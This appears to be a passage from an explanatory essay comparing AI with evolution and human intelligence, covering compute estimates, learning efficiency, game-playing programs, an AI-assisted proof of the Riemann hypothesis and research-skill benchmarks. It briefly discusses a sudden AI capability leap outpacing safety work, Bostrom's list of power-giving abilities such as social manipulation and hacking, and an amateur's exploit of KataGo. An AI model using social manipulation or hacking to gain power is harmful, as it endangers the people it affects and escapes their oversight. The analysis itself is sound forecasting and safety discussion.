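The figure is very rough. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt collected criticisms of it in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2024), including that it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. A simple environment would add almost nothing to the total, but simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10^60 FLOP.

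Ahuja and Schmidt also proposed a tighter upper limit of 2 × 10^40, based on the energy that the Earth receives from the sun. That looks far too low for this method. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or roughly 3 × 10^33 joules over 600 million years. At the brain's 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, this is enough for about 10^47 FLOP. This limit is much looser than Cotra's estimate because hardly any sunlight powers a brain.

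On Cotra's figures, a large training run in 2026 does about as much computing as evolution did in four minutes. Yet the resulting models can write programs and essays, which no animal except humans can do. Gradient descent achieves far more per operation than natural selection did. But the models also learned from text written by people, who already had evolved brains and thousands of years of culture, and evolution had no comparable help.

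### Does evolution's success tell us how hard intelligence is?

In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a bias in some writers' argument that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because a blind process did. However rarely intelligence evolves, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did. If it evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, producing it by replaying evolution would take a million attempts on average, raising the compute needed from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. Ege Erdil's correction, the largest of this kind that Ahuja and Schmidt list, is also a factor of a million.

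The size of the bias depends on a philosophical dispute. Suppose there are 10^20 suitable planets and two theories of how often intelligence evolves, on half of them or on one in 10^12. Under both theories someone exists to ask the question, so on one view our existence favours neither. On another, we should favour theories in proportion to how many observers they predict, and the first theory predicts 500 billion times as many.

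Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that the bias affects less. Octopuses and crows evolved intelligence in lineages that didn't lead to us, and we would be here to ask the question even if they hadn't. Their abilities suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not a rare accident. The evidence is weaker for the step from clever animals to people, which only our lineage has made. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection loses either all or a moderate part of its force, depending on how philosophers settle the dispute, and that the argument from evolution's success has other problems.

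The objection is a problem for anyone who wants to copy evolution or use it to estimate how hard AI is to build, but it weakens the argument from evolution's limits much less. If human intelligence was a lucky accident, selection is even worse at finding intelligence than it seems, which leaves more room for a better method.

### Pope's case against the comparison

Pope argues that human evolution is a bad model for AI training. He was answering people who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI's abilities that safety methods don't keep up with. They point out that human abilities grew enormously within a tiny part of evolutionary time, and expect the same of AI.

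Pope explains that explosion by comparing how fast brains and genes learn. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, while selection changes the genes slightly once a generation. A brain that updates itself twice a second for 20 years would make about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. Nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, but human culture made it possible to pass some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

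AI developers put most of their computing into training one large model, and they keep its weights. They don't train for a billion steps, delete the result and keep only a small change to the starting conditions. This means there isn't a large amount of wasted learning to recover, so Pope sees no reason to expect a leap like the one humans made. He still thinks fast progress is possible if AI systems start to do AI research or collect their own training data, but he expects it to be less abrupt.

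One reply is that today's models do lose some of what they learn. A model can pick up the rules of a new game from a page of instructions, but as Erden notes, this leaves its weights unchanged, so the knowledge is gone when the conversation ends. Millions of copies may solve the same problem separately every day. If developers found a good way to keep what all the copies learn, progress might jump, for much the same reason it did when culture let people pass on what they learned. The jump would probably be smaller, since the model already starts with most of what people have written down.

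Another reply is that the speed of a leap matters more than its cause. If AI research by AI systems doubled the rate of progress every few months, safety researchers would have little time to react, even though nothing similar happened in human evolution. Pope answers that people can study these feedback loops in advance with experiments on current systems, which is true at least of the loops' early stages.

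Pope's argument concerns how suddenly AI will improve, and it doesn't count against the claim that machines can surpass the brain. He describes evolution's use of computing as "shockingly inefficient" and attributes the breadth of human abilities mainly to culture rather than to a small change in the brain's design. If he is right, a machine might overtake people by learning from more and better material, even if its learning method is no better than the brain's.

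### The words a child hears

The brain learns language from far less data than language models use. A child who hears 15,000 words a day has heard about 100 million by the age of 18. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is more than 2,000 times as many words as the child heard. Cotra equates those tokens to about 100 lifetimes of reading. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) used 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3.

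Blind children learn to speak and reason well, so sight can't explain most of the gap, though it is a common explanation. Sighted children do receive more data than language models. An eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, or about 4 × 10^15 bits in 18 years of waking life. That is around 15 times the data in Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, which amount to about 2.5 × 10^14 bits.

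Evolution may have given children a head start. Cotra suggests that babies might be born with some grasp of faces, the structure of language and simple physics. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, a small fraction of the size of a large model's weights, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain, so it has no room for encyclopaedic knowledge. People probably inherit a good way of learning, with a few useful assumptions built in.

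The comparison is also unfair in one way, because the models learn far more than any child does, including dozens of languages and much of medicine and law. Models can learn grammar from much less text. In the BabyLM Challenge of 2023, researchers trained small models on at most 100 million words, going over the same text many times. On language tests, the best of these beat some models trained on trillions of words. The gap between models and children is probably much wider for reasoning and for skills that few texts explain.

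Developers have also had little reason to limit how much data their methods need. Internet text was plentiful and computing was expensive, so they chose methods that made the best use of computing. Animals, by contrast, can't safely learn to recognise a leopard from a thousand encounters, so selection strongly favoured brains that learn from a few examples.

The brain's way of learning therefore seems to be one of evolution's better designs, and engineers haven't matched it. It shows that learning can be much more efficient than today's training. If engineers find a method this good, they can apply it to trillions of words, while a person has time to hear only a few hundred million.

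## AI systems measured against people

A system that needs far more text than a child to learn a language may still end up more capable than any adult. Board games have the longest record of machines overtaking people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have kept improving since. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of

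1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points a game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 is the highest rating any person has reached, while the best programs are at about 3,600 on lists of computer players. With a gap of 700 points, Carlsen at his best would score fewer than two points in 100 games. The two lists are only loosely connected, because programs mostly play each other, but nobody doubts which side is stronger.

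Go programs, like chess programs, kept improving after they passed the human level. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Chess programs may now be close to a limit set by the rules of the game. The best ones draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers make them start from positions that favour one side.

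For some years after 1997, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but that advantage has since disappeared. Superhuman programs can also have odd weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional. Using a tactic discovered by another computer program, he slowly surrounded KataGo's stones in a large loop, and KataGo failed to detect the danger.

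### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions.

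Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration. Alpöge planned to combine two very different ideas, which worked in a simplified version of the problem, and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. After that, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude suggested how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts (√*X* for a sum over numbers up to *X*). The chain imitates a property that Sergei Stepanov used in an older argument to settle a similar question about polynomials, which can be zero several times over at one point, as *x*² is at 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this property.

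The work took about six weeks. Its timeline starts on 6 October, with a related argument that OpenAI had announced, and ends on 16 November. It is hard to tell how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. An unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August, but that may have been a weaker model. Human guidance could also be a temporary advantage, as it was in chess.

Nobody can read the whole proof, which is 17 million lines long. Alpöge published it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and volunteers verified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what they checked:

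1. The statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, agreed on this, and two of them come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

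*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check that found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The check also confirmed a shorter version, of 76,000 lines, that Anthropic staff and Claude posted five days after the first. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but can't yet fully explain why. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long, needed the help of three AI systems, and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

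Most forecasters had expected the proof much later; a week before it appeared, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was around 2035. Human mathematicians may not have been far behind, though. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a rival draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready.

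### About 4,000 open problems

OpenAI's results are much broader. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were making progress on it at the same time, using a programme that two other mathematicians had started. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

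On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, with results on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average computing used was equivalent to three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

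Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first errors. A wrong sign invalidated one paper and two others that depended on it. Many of the remaining proofs come with Lean code, which rules out mistakes of this kind.

We can't compare the 9% with a human success rate, because nobody has asked a group of mathematicians to spend an afternoon on each of the same problems. They would probably solve very few, since specialists had left these problems open. No single mathematician has the knowledge to work productively in so many fields.

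### Choosing experiments

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a proof needs no laboratory. AI research requires experiments, and it matters especially because systems that do it well could help build better ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code.

The researchers set eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only describe an experiment. A second AI system, the same one for every participant, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The model then chose its next experiment. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The researchers also recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, who worked under the same conditions. At least two experts attempted each task, and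 the best human attempt became the standard.

A model that reaches a score in 20 hours is twice as efficient as an expert who needs 40 hours to reach the same score. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has improved much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

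The models won without original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. About 92% of them used or combined published methods unchanged, and the other 8% modified one. Perhaps the tasks didn't reward originality, or 40 hours on one chip left too little time for it.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

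Every task also came with a quick and accurate score, which research seldom provides. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts had still worked with the score, so the lower figure understates the model's relative efficiency, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance.

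### Easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and looked for easy questions that models get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 136 such questions, each in four slightly different versions. To test consistency, the team calculated how often a model would be right in all 16 attempts at a question, four at each version.

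| Measure | Five best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% | 91% |
| Right at least once in 16 attempts | 100% | Not measured |
| Right in all 16 attempts | 86% on average | Not measured |

On a single attempt, the best models did better than the average person, even though the choice of questions favoured people. The team kept a question only if at least three of four people had solved it and at least one of a group of slightly older models had failed it. The human score also covers only one version of each question.

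The models got all 16 answers right 86% of the time, which doesn't show that people are more consistent. A person with a 91% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time if their mistakes were random. People's mistakes surely cluster on the harder questions, so the true figure would be higher, but nobody has measured it. The models' mistakes cluster too, since with random mistakes their 97% accuracy would give 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time.

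Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. Giving a model more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. A person who miscounts objects, by contrast, can usually correct the mistake by looking again.

### Judging research ideas

Models also do badly at telling good research proposals from weaker ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the team estimated that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points on 92 pairs, so even the best model's score is hard to distinguish from luck.

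Two more studies from November found a similar weakness in other fields. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models that had access only to research up to 2025, and compared them with papers people published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which judged the AI proposals nearly as well presented but much less likely to succeed. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst.

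Unlike the mathematical results, tests that score a model on its agreement with experts can't show that it has overtaken people, because a model with better judgement would lose points wherever it was right and the experts were wrong. A score only a little above chance is still a bad sign, since a better judge would presumably agree with experienced researchers on the obvious cases.

### Is "smarter than humans" well defined?

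Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He wrote that intelligence combines many abilities, and that different minds have different mixtures of them. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Engineers also face trade-offs, so no single system can be the best at everything.

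Machines overtook the best people at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at the half marathon in 2026, but they still trail at judging research proposals. Because progress varies so much by task, there may never be a single date on which AI as a whole reaches the human level.

The forecast that machines will surpass people doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. People are smarter than squirrels without being at least as good at everything, and they decide whether a wood full of squirrels becomes a car park because they are better at the things that give a species power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six of these: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. A system that was far ahead on all six could be very dangerous even if it failed at simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs. The trade-offs that Kevin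 Kelly describes are also less of an obstacle for a company, which can run many specialised systems, than for a brain that has to do everything itself.

His point does make it risky to generalise from one success. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so we would expect someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis to cope with most intellectual work. Models have a different pattern of strengths. Williams suggests that they may solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky disagrees. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the same methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

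The evidence partly supports Yudkowsky. Models beat the experts at choosing experiments when they had a clear score, seemed to lose much of that lead without one, and do worst where expert opinion is the only way to judge the result. A reliable test also limits the harm failures do. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 91% of its problems, but people could ignore those failures. Errors do much more harm in a long task without such checks. If a system gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task without an error only 37% of the time.

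Testability can't be the whole explanation, because anyone can check how many mugs have no steam. Evolution may also be part of it. Animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years, while people have done advanced mathematics for a few thousand. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that the skills evolution has refined for longest are the hardest to reproduce in machines. If he was right, a machine outperforming people in mathematics is little evidence of how well the brain does the jobs it evolved for. It does show that the human level in mathematics was not a natural limit.

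### Do models inherit a human ceiling?

A common objection to forecasts of superhuman AI is that language models learn by predicting human writing. They should therefore copy people's mistakes along with their knowledge, so they might match the best writers but never exceed them.

A system trained only to imitate people can outperform them, because their mistakes partly cancel out. If five advisers each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in chess in 2024. They trained a network only on games between players rated up to 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500 when it always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them, perhaps because better players' mistakes are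 less varied.

In self-play, a system learns without human examples. AlphaGo Zero's developers also trained a similar network on the games of human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network was the stronger player within a day. Human examples held the system back in Go, and the developers removed that limit by using the rules of the game to determine which moves were good.

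Language models combine the two methods. They first learn from human text, and developers then train them on problems with checkable answers, reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. A proof that Lean accepts can signal success in training, as a win does in Go.

New results in mathematics are strong evidence against a fixed ceiling, because the answers were not in the models' training text. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to contain one.

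A weaker version of the objection is that models can only combine ideas that people have already had. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does rely on a great deal of published mathematics, including Stepanov's argument. But human mathematicians mostly work this way too. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Alpöge's account sounds more like a new connection. Even if models can only combine existing ideas, they may go far beyond any individual, since no person has read more than a tiny part of what there is to combine.

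The objection is strongest where there is no way to check the answer. To improve a model's judgement of research proposals, developers can train it on experts' opinions, but this may well pass on the experts' limits. The equivalent of a won game would be the outcome of the research, which can take years and millions of dollars to find out.
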